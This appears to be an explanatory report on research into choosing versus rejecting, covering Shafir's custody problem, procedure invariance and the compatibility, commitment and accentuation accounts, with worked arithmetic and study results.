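# Choosing versus rejecting: when the way of asking changes which option wins

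## The custody question and the rule it seems to break

An experimenter can ask people which of two options they would take or which they would give up. The answers should mirror each other, since anyone who would take the first would give up the second. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Eldar Shafir (1993) reported a series of experiments in which they did not. People picked an option with marked strengths and marked weaknesses disproportionately often under both questions. Psychologists have since offered several explanations. They also disagree about how reliably the pattern appears, because later attempts to repeat the original experiments mostly failed.

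### The custody problem

In the first problem in the series, participants imagined serving on the jury in a divorce case over sole custody of an only child. The economic, social and emotional facts were ambiguous, so they were to decide from a few observations about each parent. Half of the 170 participants said which parent they would award sole custody to, and the other half read the same text and said which parent they would deny it to. Shafir and Cheek (2024) reprint the problem with its original results in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*. The table pairs the parents' features by topic, but participants saw a separate list for each parent.

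| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Average | Above average |
| Health | Average | Minor problems |
| Work | Average working hours | Lots of work-related travel |
| Relationship with the child | Reasonable rapport | Very close |
| Social life | Relatively stable | Extremely active |
| **Award custody to** | 36% | 64% |
| **Deny custody to** | 45% | 55% |

Most of the jurors asked to award custody to one parent chose Parent B, but most of those asked to deny custody to one parent also chose Parent B, which leaves the child with Parent A.

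Shafir designed the two parents to differ in how strongly people felt about their features. In pilot tests, people had rated the valence of each feature on its own, meaning how good or bad it is in a parent. According to Shafir and Cheek, Parent A's features were all rated neutral, so they gave a juror no strong reason to award or deny custody. Parent B's income and closeness to the child were rated highly positive, the travel and health problems clearly negative, and the active social life close to neutral. Parent B is the enriched option, with more and stronger advantages and drawbacks. Parent A is the plain option, with few strong points either way; the research papers call it "impoverished". Both labels depend on how people feel about the features, and those feelings can change even when the descriptions stay the same.

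### Procedure invariance

The jurors' answers seem to break a rule called procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a paper that dates from 1988, define it as the requirement that equivalent procedures for assessing preferences give the same order of preference. Procedures are equivalent if a rational person would have to treat them as the same question. They compare assessing preferences to weighing objects. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and a scale that weighs one object at a time should agree with it. If the two disagreed, one would suspect the instruments, because each object has a definite weight however one measures it. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that each person has a definite ranking of the options, which any sound method of asking will reveal.

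Slovic points out in *The Construction of Preference* that without this assumption, economists cannot represent a person's preferences as the maximization of utility, the numerical value that economic theory attaches to each option. Suppose a person takes B over A when asked to choose, but gives up B and keeps A when asked to reject. No pair of utilities can fit both answers, because B's would have to be higher than A's in the first case and lower in the second.

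Slovic separates procedure invariance from description invariance, the rule that preferences should not depend on how the options are worded. The familiar framing experiments, in which people decide differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, test description invariance. In the custody problem, every juror reads the same description of each parent, and only the response they are asked for differs. This report calls the two versions the choose frame ("which do you take?") and the reject frame ("which do you give up?").

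Choosing one option is the same as rejecting the other only if there are exactly two options and exactly one will be selected. The custody problem meets both conditions on any ordinary reading, since there are two parents and one of them will have sole custody. A juror could deny custody to Parent B without awarding it to Parent A only on a strained reading, such as one where the child goes to a grandparent. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, calls the two tasks logically interchangeable.

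Psychologists had found failures of procedure invariance well before 1993. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where they showed gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 in 12 to lose 24. The second offered 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 in 12 to lose 5. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists tried to eliminate such reversals with higher stakes and tighter controls, but mostly failed. Slovic reports that two later teams succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

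Choosing a bet and pricing it are different tasks, though. Someone who has to give a price in dollars may well start from the dollar amounts in the bet. Both custody questions ask the juror to name one of two parents. If the answers still diverge, the difference between the tasks that causes this must be subtle.

### Looking for reasons

One response to these findings is to drop the assumption that people already have a fixed ranking of their options. In Slovic's account, people often construct a preference while they answer, particularly when the options are complex or unfamiliar. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, in *Reason-based choice* (1993), proposed that people facing a hard choice look for reasons, and make them up if they find none, to settle the conflict and justify the decision to themselves and others. In an experiment by Tversky and Shafir that illustrates the idea, participants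 saw two gambles and could either pick one or pay a dollar to add a third, drawn at random from a list they had already read. Some saw a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, a hard choice because each gamble is better in one respect. Others saw the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14, an easy choice because the first is plainly better. Of those shown the hard pair, 64% paid for another option, compared with 40% of those shown the easy pair. The 65% chance of $15 was available in both pairs, so people who only compared its value with the value of searching further would have had no more reason to pay when shown the hard pair. But those shown the hard pair had no decisive reason to pick one gamble and stop searching.

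On this view, the question can affect the answer because it determines whether people need reasons to choose an option or to reject it. A juror asked to award custody can cite Parent B's closeness to the child, while a juror asked to deny it can cite Parent B's travel. Parent A has few traits that would support either decision. This could explain the custody result, but it leaves open how much more weight people give a reason when it fits the question, and whether something simpler could produce the same percentages.

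### Measuring the gap between the frames

Three percentages help compare the explanations. An option's choose share is the percentage of people in the choose frame who choose it. Its reject share is the percentage of people in the reject frame who reject it, and its keep share is the percentage who don't reject it, or 100 minus the reject share. Parent B has a choose share of 64%, a reject share of 55% and a keep share of 45%.

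The usual test adds the share of people who choose an option to the share who reject it. If rejecting is simply the reverse of choosing, the sum is 100, because everyone who does not choose an option would reject it. Parent B's sum is 64 + 55 = 119, and Parent A's is 36 + 45 = 81. With two options, the sums always total 200, so one parent's excess over 100 equals the other's shortfall.

A sum of 119 has no obvious meaning taken alone. It becomes easier to read after one step of algebra. Write *c* for the choose share, *r* for the reject share and *k* for the keep share. Since *k* = 100 − *r*,

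*c* + *r* − 100 = *c* − (100 − *r*) = *c* − *k*.

Parent B would get the child from 64% of jurors when they are asked whom to award custody, and from 45% (100 − 55) when they are asked whom to deny it. The difference is 19 points, which is also the amount by which 64 and 55 add up to more than 100 (64 − 45 = 64 + 55 − 100 = 19). Some papers report "a sum above 100" and others "a stronger preference in choosing than in rejecting", but these are the same result.

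Shafir and Cheek report *z* = 2.48 (*p* < .02) for the sum of 119. An ordinary comparison of 64% with 45%, in two groups of 85, gives 2.49, the same value apart from rounding. The estimate is imprecise, however, because with groups of that size the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 4 to about 34 percentage points.

Each juror answered only one of the questions, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. Inferring what the same people would have done under the other question requires assuming that the two halves of the sample were alike. Suppose every juror had answered both questions, with neither answer affecting the other. Some would have favored the same parent each time, including a share *s* who favored Parent B. A share *p* would have named Parent B twice, both awarding and denying B custody, and a share *q* would have named Parent A twice. B's choose share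 is then *s* + *p*, its keep share is *s* + *q*, and the shift is *p* − *q*. A shift of 19 points therefore means that at least 19 jurors in 100 would have named Parent B under both questions. The true figure could be as high as 55 if many others would have named Parent A twice. Likewise, a sum of exactly 100 would not prove that people are consistent, since *p* and *q* could be large but equal.

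### A sum above 100 and a double majority

Most choosers also chose Parent B, and most rejecters rejected Parent B. This double majority is a stronger result than a sum above 100, which requires only that the choose share be larger than the keep share. A double majority requires the choose share to be above 50 and the keep share to be below 50, so the winner changes with the question.

Suppose that 80% of people choose an option and 35% reject it. The sum is 115 and the shift is 15 points, yet the option wins in both frames, by 80 to 20 and by 65 to 35. An option that 40% choose and 75% reject has the same sum but loses in both frames. In each example, a committee deciding by majority vote would reach the same decision whichever question its chair asked. If a single person decided, the question would still change the option's chance of winning by 15 points.

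The two claims are easy to confuse. The subtitle of Shafir's 1993 paper, "Why some options are both better and worse than others", suggests the double majority. In the abstract, Shafir makes the weaker claim that people choose and reject the enriched option relatively more often than the plain one. Shafir and Cheek likewise report that the 1993 experiments generally found sums above 100, but that only some found a majority under both questions.

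In the custody problem itself, the evidence for the stronger claim is weak. The 55% in the reject frame is 47 of 85 jurors. If five of them had denied custody to Parent A instead, there would have been no double majority, but the sum would still have been about 113. A 47-to-38 split could easily occur by chance if opinion were evenly divided. The 64% in the choose frame and the gap between the two frames are much harder to attribute to chance.

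A person who reviews plans proposed by AI systems may be told to approve one plan or to veto plans until one is left. When there are only two plans, these instructions correspond to the two custody questions. If the asymmetry carries over, the wording of the instruction would affect how often a plan with large benefits and large risks goes ahead. With a double majority, that plan would usually pass when reviewers are asked to approve and usually fail when they are asked to veto.

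Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, reviews the proposed explanations. Under Shafir's compatibility account, advantages weigh more when people choose and drawbacks weigh more when they reject. Wedell (1997) proposed the accentuation account, in which choosing magnifies any difference between the options, so the better one gains in the choose frame whether or not it is the enriched one. Chen and Proctor (2017) argued for a noisy-rejection account, in which rejecting is simply the harder task, so answers in the reject frame contain more errors and lie closer to 50:50.

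## Advantages weigh more in choosing, drawbacks in rejecting

Shafir explains the custody result with stimulus-response compatibility, a principle from the design of controls. People respond faster and more accurately when the response matches the stimulus. Shafir proposed that people give more weight to an option's advantages when choosing and to its drawbacks when rejecting, because those features match the task.

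### From stove knobs to prices

*Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, 1990) illustrates compatibility with a kitchen stove. Four burners in a square are easier to control with knobs in a square than with knobs in a row. Compatibility also depends on the type of response. People react to a light faster by pointing than by speaking, but to a sound faster by speaking.

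Slovic and colleagues proposed that information carries more weight in a judgment when it is compatible with the answer a person has to give. They suggested that this happens because using information that doesn't match the response requires extra mental steps, which takes effort and can introduce errors, and because the response can direct attention to the features that match it. They illustrate this with Tversky's earlier work on similarity. People give more weight to shared features when judging how similar two countries are, and to distinguishing features when judging how different they are. East and West Germany had many features of both kinds, so people judged them both more similar to each other and more different from each other than Sri Lanka and Nepal. Shafir's later enriched option likewise had more of both advantages and drawbacks than the alternative.

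In their first experiment, Slovic and colleagues gave 77 Stanford students the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of each of twelve large American companies. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by 1987 market value. Both sets of predictions should put the companies in the same order. But students who predicted dollar values gave the 1986 market value 64% of the combined weight of the two facts, while those who predicted ranks gave it only 32%.

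Students who had to produce a dollar figure may have started from the one they were shown and adjusted it too little, which is known as anchoring. To rule this out, the researchers ran a study in which nobody had to give a number. They showed 78 undergraduates pairs of students, one with the better letter grade in one course and the other with the better class rank in another. Half predicted which student would get the higher grade in a history course, and half predicted which would get the higher rank. The first group picked the student with the better letter grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% for the second. The gap is small, but this result is their closest to the custody problem, because both groups answered by picking one of two people and only the question differed.

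Compatibility also helps to explain the casino gamblers' reversals, since setting a price in dollars should draw attention to the dollar payoffs and away from the chances of winning. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 University of Oregon students some bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as movie passes and a trip to Hawaii. Reversals fell from 41% of cases with cash to 24% with the other prizes. The students chose the safer bet about equally often in both sets (63% and 66%), so the drop came from how they priced the bets.

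The reversals also occur without risk. When the options were payments due after different delays, students chose the smaller, earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on it only 25% of the time. People price options one by one, which could have caused the reversal. A new group therefore rated the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20, also one by one, and rated the earlier payment higher in 76% of cases, so the reversal depended on having to answer in dollars. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* describes a related bias in experiments that controlled for framing effects. People give an attribute more weight when they use it as the unit for trading off another.

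### From prices to pros and cons

A payoff is compatible with a price because both are in dollars. "Award" and "deny" share no unit with a parent's income or travel, and Slovic and colleagues treated choice as neutral in scale compatibility. To apply the compatibility principle to choosing and rejecting, Shafir had to extend it from units to meaning. Advantages are compatible with choosing because they are reasons to take an option, and drawbacks are compatible with rejecting because they are reasons to give one up.

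Both original reasons for expecting a compatibility effect apply here. A juror awarding custody who wants to count Parent B's travel has to take the extra step of turning a point against B into a point for A. The question can also direct the juror's attention toward merits or faults.

This extension inherits a weakness in the principle, because psychologists have no independent way to measure compatibility. If they inferred it from the size of the effect, the explanation would be circular. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the concept is still testable when the direction is clear in advance, as with a turn signal that moves left for a left turn. People may agree on left and right but not on finer details. In a survey of 222 people described in *Control-Display Relationships on the Four-Burner Range*, 98% agreed that the knobs on the right should control the burners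 on the right, but they had at least four common views about which knob should go with which burner, and none predominated. For choosing and rejecting, the direction seems about as clear as left and right, since few people would give strong winds as a reason to book a beach vacation. The expected size of the effect is much less clear, and the principle does not determine it.

The account can be written as a simple formula. Let *P* be the total value of an option's advantages, *N* the total value of its drawbacks, which is negative, and *w* the weight a person puts on drawbacks. Then

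score = *P* + *wN*,

where *w* is smaller in the choose frame than in the reject frame. People choose the option with the higher score or reject the one with the lower score. In *Choosing versus rejecting*, the weight of advantages changes between the frames as well as the weight of drawbacks. One weight is enough to represent both changes, because the order of the two scores depends only on how much drawbacks count relative to advantages.

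Suppose an enriched option has advantages worth +10 and drawbacks worth −8, while a plain option has +4 and −3. Suppose also that people weight drawbacks by 0.5 when choosing and by 2 when rejecting.

| | Advantages | Drawbacks | Score when choosing (*w* = 0.5) | Score when rejecting (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched option | +10 | −8 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 16 = −6 |
| Plain option | +4 | −3 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

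The enriched option wins by 6 to 2.5 in the choose frame. In the reject frame it has the lower score, −6 against −2, so the same person gives it up. The order flips where the scores are equal:

10 − 8*w* = 4 − 3*w*, so *w* = 6/5 = 1.2.

In general, the tipping point is the enriched option's lead in advantages divided by its excess of drawbacks. The person's answers conflict only if the weight on drawbacks is below the tipping point in choosing and above it in rejecting. With a weight of 0.5 in choosing and 1 in rejecting, the person in the example would keep the enriched option both times, even though drawbacks count twice as much in rejecting. If the two options had equal drawbacks, changing the weight would not alter their order.

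The formula also shows how a change in weight would affect the percentages. People value features differently, so each person has their own tipping point. If everyone uses the same two weights and makes no mistakes, the enriched option's choose share is the percentage of people whose tipping point is above the choosing weight. Its keep share is the percentage whose tipping point is above the higher, rejecting weight. The difference between the two shares is the percentage whose tipping point lies between the weights, which can't be negative however popular the enriched option is. The compatibility account therefore predicts that the enriched option's sum of shares will be at least 100 and the plain option's at most 100.

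### Vacations, lotteries and candidates

After the custody case, Shafir tried the two questions on vacations, courses, two pairs of lotteries, ice cream and political candidates, and extended them to problems with more than two options.

In the vacation problem, one destination had plenty of sunshine, gorgeous beaches and an ultra-modern hotel, but also very cold water, strong winds and no nightlife. The other had average weather, beaches and nightlife, medium-temperature water and a medium-quality hotel. Half of the participants said which one they would prefer. The others imagined that they had reservations at both and had to cancel one. Downs and Shafir (1999) recount in *Why some are perceived as more confident and more insecure* that two thirds of the choosers preferred the first destination, but nearly half of those asked to cancel gave it up, so the two shares add up to 115 percent.

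The candidate problem is a harder test because most people disliked the enriched option. When participants chose whom to vote for, 21% picked the enriched candidate. When they chose whom to reject, 92% rejected that candidate and 8% rejected the plain one. The plain candidate won under both questions, but by a wider margin when participants were rejecting.

The table sets these two results beside the custody problem. All of the figures are for the enriched option.

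| Problem | Choose share | Reject share | Keep share | Sum of shares | Result for the enriched option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64% | 55% | 45% | 119 | Wins when choosing, loses when rejecting |
| Vacation | 67% | 48% | 52% | 115 | Wins in both frames |
| Candidates | 21% | 92% | 8% | 113 | Loses in both frames |

The three sums are similar, but only in the custody problem did most people who were asked to choose pick the same option that most people who were asked to reject turned down. The formula is consistent with all three results. The simple version assumes that people differ only in their tipping points. On that assumption, 52% of participants would take the enriched vacation under both questions, 33% would take it under neither, and the other 15% would answer differently depending on the question. For the enriched candidate, the figures are 8%, 79% and 13%.

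The candidate result is especially useful because simpler explanations don't fit it well. If people just made more random mistakes when rejecting, the share who kept the enriched candidate should have been closer to 50% than the share who chose it. Instead it was further away, at 8% compared with 21%. The enriched candidate also couldn't have done better in choosing because most people thought it was the better of the two, since most preferred the other one. If people give drawbacks more weight when rejecting, its share should fall, as it did. But this is one problem with one pair of candidates, and some peculiarity of the descriptions could have affected how people read the question.

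To make an enriched option, Shafir starts with two options, one better than the other, and adds a drawback to the better one. The enriched option needn't have a long list of extreme features. Suppose one ice cream is worth +10 for its taste, another is worth +6, and neither has a drawback. Everyone with those values ends up with the first one whether choosing or rejecting. Now add a health warning worth −5 to the better ice cream. It leads by 4 in advantages but has 5 more in drawbacks, so the order flips when drawbacks get 0.8 times the weight of advantages. With the weights used earlier, the better-tasting ice cream wins by 7.5 to 6 in the choose frame and loses by 0 to 6 in the reject frame.

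The enriched option wins in both frames at any plausible weight if its drawback is trivial, and loses in both if the drawback is severe. An experimenter who wants a double majority therefore has to find a drawback that falls between these extremes for most participants. Unless the drawback is large, the recipe also tends to produce enriched options that people like better overall, so a high sum of shares could reflect the option's popularity instead of its mix of strengths and weaknesses.

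### One person, both questions

Shafir also asked 248 people both which of two lotteries they would choose and which they would reject. Of these people, 22% chose and rejected the same lottery, and for 74% of that group it was the enriched one.

These percentages correspond to about 40 people who named the enriched lottery twice and about 14 who named the plain lottery twice, or about 16% and 6% of the whole group. The difference of 10 or 11 points is the shift between the frames, so the enriched lottery's sum of shares was about 111.

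The formula cannot explain why some people both chose and rejected the plain lottery. Giving drawbacks more weight when rejecting can make someone choose and then reject the enriched option, but never the plain one. At least some of the inconsistent answers must therefore have had another cause, most likely mistakes or changes of mind.

Mistakes could explain why 22% of the answers were inconsistent, but the simplest kind of mistake would not explain why they split unevenly between the two lotteries. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference and answers each question wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the other question. Someone who prefers the enriched lottery names it in answer to both questions by choosing correctly and rejecting wrongly, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*). Someone who prefers the plain lottery names the enriched one both times by choosing wrongly and rejecting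 correctly, which has the same probability. So does naming the plain lottery both times, whichever lottery the person prefers. An error rate of about one in eight would produce 22% inconsistent answers, but they would divide evenly between the two lotteries, whichever was more popular.

So either the weights changed or people made mistakes at different rates under the two questions. If rejecting caused more mistakes and most people preferred the enriched lottery, mistakes could also have produced a split in its favor. The test shows that the asymmetry can occur within one person's answers, but it does not isolate compatibility as the cause. Shafir and Cheek now allow that compatibility, accentuation and simple response errors may all contribute to the difference between choosing and rejecting.

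### Why regret and loss aversion are not enough

Shafir thinks that neither the wish to avoid regret nor loss aversion is enough to explain the results without compatibility. Loss aversion means that a loss affects people more than a gain of the same size.

Regret about the outcome cannot by itself explain why choosing and rejecting lead to different results, because a traveler who books the windy beach and one who cancels the average beach end up in the same place and have passed up the same alternative. Regret could make a difference if people feel more responsible for the option they name. But choosers would then be wary of naming the enriched option because its serious drawbacks could make the choice look foolish, and rejecters would be wary of naming it because they would be giving up its great advantages. Both would name it less often, and its sum of shares would fall below 100.

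Loss aversion predicts the opposite of what Shafir found, even in the vacation problem, where it looks more promising because people in the reject frame already hold two reservations and have to lose one. If losses count double in the earlier example, a person who starts with nothing and takes the enriched option gains 10 and takes on drawbacks of 8, which count as 16, for a total of −6. The plain option comes to 4 − 6 = −2, so this person chooses the plain one. A person who starts with both and gives up the enriched option loses advantages of 10, which count as 20, and escapes drawbacks of 8, for a total of −12. Giving up the plain option comes to −8 + 3 = −5, so this person keeps the enriched one. Loss aversion of this kind would therefore make the enriched option do worse in choosing and better in rejecting.

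The custody problem makes it harder to defend either idea by assuming a different starting point or a different kind of regret, because the jurors do not own either parent and will not live with the result. In the experiments Downs and Shafir ran next, participants had nothing to gain or give up.

### More confident and more insecure

Downs and Shafir studied judgments about people rather than decisions. Someone judging which of two people is more honest, or more dishonest, may look for acts that fit the adjective in the question. They will know of more acts of both kinds by the person they know more about, so they may judge that person both more honest and more dishonest, although the two judgments would usually conflict. In these experiments, the better-known person is the enriched option, and a pair of opposite adjectives replaces choosing and rejecting.

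In a study by H. Neuthaler, 117 Princeton undergraduates read about two small-business owners. Mike gave money to charity and volunteered on weekends, but he also smoked in public and flirted with employees. Jon played racquetball, enjoyed classical music and read suspense novels, which have little bearing on his morals. When asked who was more moral, 52% of the students picked Mike. When asked who was more immoral, 72% of a separate group also picked Mike. He therefore had a majority on both questions, and the two percentages sum to 124.

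Downs and Shafir tested whether readers just pick the character with the more vivid description. They gave 317 students new pairs of descriptions and added one adjective that fitted only the plain character. In one pair, a student named Bill had a detailed life with an old Jaguar and a place on the lacrosse team, while the sparse description of John mentioned an arrest for shoplifting. Asked who was more dishonest, 98% picked John, so the students were not assigning every trait to the richer description. Bill's sums still averaged 109 across the four pairs of opposite adjectives. For a second pair of characters, both artists, the better-described one averaged 116.

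The next study used only the names of famous people, so participants had to rely on what they already knew. Two hundred volunteers in Berkeley, California, compared well-known figures with less familiar ones in similar occupations. According to Shafir and Cheek, 61% judged Ronald Reagan more confident than John Major, and 71% judged him more insecure, which gives a sum of 132. Most results were less striking. Across all six pairs, the better-known person's sums averaged 108, and 4 of the 18 were below 100. The effect could appear even when opinions were strong. Only 31% thought Woody Allen more confident than Federico Fellini, but 88% thought him more insecure, for a sum of 119.

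Most people know themselves better than they know anyone else. In a third study, 244 Princeton undergraduates compared themselves with their resident advisor, an older student whom most of them hardly knew. They tended to say they were both more honest and more dishonest than the advisor, and both more timid and bolder. The sums averaged 109 and exceeded 100 for seven of the eight pairs of adjectives. A wish to look good cannot explain this pattern, since the students claimed more of the bad traits as well as the good ones.

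For their last study, Downs and Shafir asked 69 people to explain their judgments of famous pairs. The better-known person's sums averaged 110. A rater who did not know which adjective each participant had seen sorted the reasons by the adjective they supported. Of the reasons that clearly supported one adjective or its opposite, 84% supported the adjective in the question. The reasons also concerned the better-known person about three times as often as the other. The account requires both results, since it holds that people look for evidence that matches the question and that the enriched option supplies more of it.

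People can make up such reasons after they have decided, so the explanations do not prove that matching evidence caused the judgments. Eye movements measure attention more directly. Yoon and Venkatraman (2025), in another paper titled *Choosing Versus Rejecting*, tracked people's eyes as they decided between consumer goods. People looked more selectively at the alternatives that fitted the task when choosing than when rejecting. This supports a link between the question and attention, but one that is stronger for choosing. Under the simplest version of compatibility, people would focus on the bad options when rejecting as much as on the good ones when choosing.

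In the two studies of famous people, the effects also tended to be larger for pairs with larger gaps in familiarity, as the account implies. The correlations were 0.57 and 0.63, but there were few pairs and neither correlation was statistically significant.

A more basic difficulty is that opposite adjectives are less strictly opposed than choosing and rejecting. Mike did more good things and more bad things than Jon, so someone could reasonably call him both more moral and more immoral. When Downs and Shafir asked people whether one person could be both, 69% said this was sometimes or often possible. A sum above 100 is therefore not always an error here, although it would be if exactly one of two parents had to get custody.

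To find out whether people would knowingly give both answers, the researchers put the opposite questions on the same page for 82 students, who again compared themselves with their advisors. The sum averaged 105.5, not reliably different from 100, compared with 118 for the same traits when separate groups answered. In 15% of cases a student picked the same person for both adjectives, and 68% of those picks were for the student rather than the advisor. Students who saw both questions together mostly made their answers agree, so it seems most people were not expressing a settled view that they were both more honest and more dishonest than someone else.

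Downs and Shafir expect the same asymmetry in selection committees. A committee that starts by weeding out weak applicants will look for faults, while one that sets out to pick a winner will look for strengths. An applicant with marked strengths and marked faults should therefore do better against an unremarkable rival when the committee is picking a winner than when it is weeding applicants out.

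## Choosing magnifies whichever option is already better

Two years after Shafir's paper, Yoav Ganzach published an experiment with the opposite result. According to Chen (2015) in *Selection Versus Rejection*, participants saw job candidates in sets of three and either selected one or rejected one. Each set contained an enriched candidate, a plain candidate and a filler who was clearly not the intended answer. Participants favored the enriched candidate less when choosing than when rejecting. With the filler left out, the percentage who selected the enriched candidate and the percentage who rejected that candidate therefore add up to less than 100, whereas Shafir had found sums above 100.

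Ganzach explained this by commitment. People have to live with the candidate they accept but not with the one they reject, so they pay more attention to faults when choosing. In the formula *P* + *wN*, the weight on drawbacks is then higher in the choose frame, the reverse of Shafir's assumption. With the weights in the earlier example swapped, the enriched option scores −6 against −2 in choosing (*w* = 2), so it is not chosen, and 6 against 2.5 in rejecting (*w* = 0.5), so it is not rejected.

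The commitment argument suits Ganzach's task better than Shafir's. Someone who rejects one of three candidates still has two left and is committed to neither, but a juror who denies custody to one of two parents decides where the child will live just as much as a juror who awards it. Still, each explanation fits one set of results and predicts the opposite of the other.

### Stretching the difference

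In 1997 Wedell pointed out that Shafir's enriched options were generally more attractive overall than the plain ones, while Ganzach's were generally less attractive. This difference could reconcile the two studies, because in both of them the more attractive option tended to do better when people were asked to choose than when they were asked to reject.

Wedell argues that people feel more committed to a choice than to a rejection, or feel more need to justify it. To justify a decision, they look for differences between the options and emphasize them, so choosing magnifies whatever difference is already there. As Wedell puts it, people are "more discriminating when choosing than when rejecting". A diner who slightly prefers either an exotic restaurant with great food and long waits or an ordinary one will prefer it more clearly when asked which to pick. The enriched option, here the exotic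 restaurant, therefore gains from the choose frame only if it is already the better one.

A logistic curve, which turns a difference in value into a percentage, makes the prediction concrete. Let *d* be the value of the enriched option minus the value of the plain one. The share of people who favor the enriched option is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

which is 50% when the options are equally good. Suppose that people respond to *d* itself when rejecting and to 2*d* when choosing. If *d* is +0.5, the keep share is 62% and the choose share, calculated from a difference of +1, is 73%. The sum of shares is 73 + 38 = 111. If *d* is −0.5, the keep share is 38%, the choose share is 27% and the sum is 27 + 62 = 89.

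Changing the weight on drawbacks instead always moves *d* in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how much worse the enriched option's drawbacks are. The table compares the two ideas, assuming the change in weight is worth 0.5 either way.

| | Enriched option better (*d* = +0.5) | Enriched option worse (*d* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep share, in every case** | 62% | 38% |
| **Drawbacks weigh less in choosing (Shafir)** | Choose share 73%, sum 111 | Choose share 50%, sum 112 |
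| **Drawbacks weigh more in choosing (Ganzach, 1995)** | Choose share 50%, sum 88 | Choose share 27%, sum 89 |
| **Choosing doubles the difference (Wedell)** | Choose share 73%, sum 111 | Choose share 27%, sum 89 |

When the enriched option is better, Shafir's and Wedell's accounts predict the same numbers, so an experiment with only such options cannot distinguish between them. When the enriched option is worse, Ganzach's original explanation makes the same predictions as Wedell's. Only Wedell's accentuation account predicts that the percentages choosing and rejecting the enriched option will sum to more than 100 when it is attractive and less than 100 when it is unattractive.

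The curve also predicts that the effect should be small when the options are nearly equal, because there is little difference to magnify, and when one is far better, because almost everyone already favors it. If the difference is doubled, the gap between the frames peaks at about 15 points, when *d* is close to 1. Magnifying a difference never changes its sign, so the same option should win in both frames. Accentuation therefore could not be the whole explanation if there were a double majority, with most people both awarding custody to Parent B and denying it to Parent B. The custody result is too close to an even split in the reject frame to settle whether there is one.

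In the second step of Wedell's explanation, choosing stretches the difference between the options. Chen suggests that choosing may instead magnify their features, making good ones seem better and bad ones worse, because people have to evaluate the features before they can know how far apart the options are. For two options the arithmetic is the same, since doubling every advantage and drawback also doubles the difference between the totals. The change matters when people judge one option at a time, because there is then no difference to stretch.

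### Restaurants, toothpaste and roommates

Wedell first replotted the data from Shafir and Ganzach. For each pair of options, the graph plotted the share of people who favored the enriched option against that option's overall attractiveness, with one line for choosing and one for rejecting. If choosing only made drawbacks weigh less, the choosing line would lie above the rejecting line throughout. If choosing magnifies differences between options, the choosing line should be steeper and the two lines should cross. In the combined data, the choosing line was steeper.

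Results from different laboratories could differ for many reasons besides the attractiveness of the options, so Wedell ran new experiments with students. The first used 26 everyday decisions, each between an enriched and a plain option, and each student saw them in either the choose frame or the reject frame. In the descriptions, which Chen reprints, the enriched toothpaste controls tartar, has dentists' backing and comes in a no-mess tube, but it is expensive and, according to another customer, has little flavor. The plain one has a mint flavor, an average price and a standard tube. The enriched university has a beautiful campus, low tuition and a high rate of job placement, but it is far from any large city and many students fail the first year.

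Wedell wrote the problems so that overall preference for the enriched option would range from about 30% to 70%. The choosing line had a slope of 1.20 and the rejecting line a slope of 0.82. If the lines cross at 50%, an enriched option with an overall preference of 70% would be chosen by about 74% of participants and rejected by about 34%, for a sum of about 108. At 30%, it would be chosen by about 26% and rejected by about 66%, for a sum of about 92. The reversal between Shafir's and Ganzach's results therefore appeared within a single experiment, with the same kind of participants and instructions.

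In the second experiment, students decided between potential roommates, each described by four personality traits. Trait words make it easier to control how good an option is on average separately from how much its features vary, because a researcher can mix mildly and strongly favorable adjectives almost at will, without the many associations that a restaurant's long waits or great food bring. The results again fitted accentuation, and did not fit models in which the weights on positive and negative traits change systematically between choosing and rejecting. This counts against both Shafir's explanation and Ganzach's original one, since both depend on such a change.

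### The measure of attractiveness

Wedell measured an option's overall attractiveness by averaging its choose share and its keep share, rather than by asking students how attractive it was. For Parent B in the custody problem, that would be (64 + 45)/2 = 54.5%. This looks circular, because the same answers supply both the attractiveness on the horizontal axis and the preferences on the vertical axis.

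Part of the result does follow from the method. Let *x* be the average of the choose share *c* and the keep share *k*. Since *c* + *k* = 2*x*, the slopes of the two lines must add up to 2. A choosing slope of about 1.2 forces a rejecting slope of about 0.8, so the two slopes are one finding and not two. (Wedell's add up to 2.02, a discrepancy that slightly unequal groups could produce.)

Which line is steeper does not follow from the method. The difference between the slopes is the covariance of *c* − *k* with *x*, divided by the variance of *x*, and this simplifies to

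slope for choosing − slope for rejecting = (Var(*c*) − Var(*k*)) / (2 Var(*x*)).

The test therefore measures whether choose shares vary more from problem to problem than keep shares do. It is not circular, because choose shares could have varied less, which would have made the rejecting line steeper. But it is less specific than the graph suggests, because other causes could produce the same result. If the choosing group were much smaller, chance alone would scatter its percentages more widely. If some people answered carelessly when rejecting, their answers would pull the keep shares toward 50% and reduce their spread, even if choosing did not magnify the better option's advantage.

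Chen dealt with the overlap by collecting separate ratings. Chen recruited 300 people online and showed them one option at a time, drawn from Wedell's problems and four pairs of lotteries. Half rated how likely they would be to choose it, from 1 to 10, and the other half how likely they would be to reject it. Chen reversed the rejection ratings, averaged the two sets and scored each enriched option as

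relative attractiveness = 0.5 + (*E* − *I*)/(*E* + *I*),

where *E* and *I* are the mean ratings of the enriched and plain options. A score of 0.5 means that the two are equally attractive. The enriched options averaged 5.19 and the plain ones 6.33, which corresponds to a score of about 0.40.

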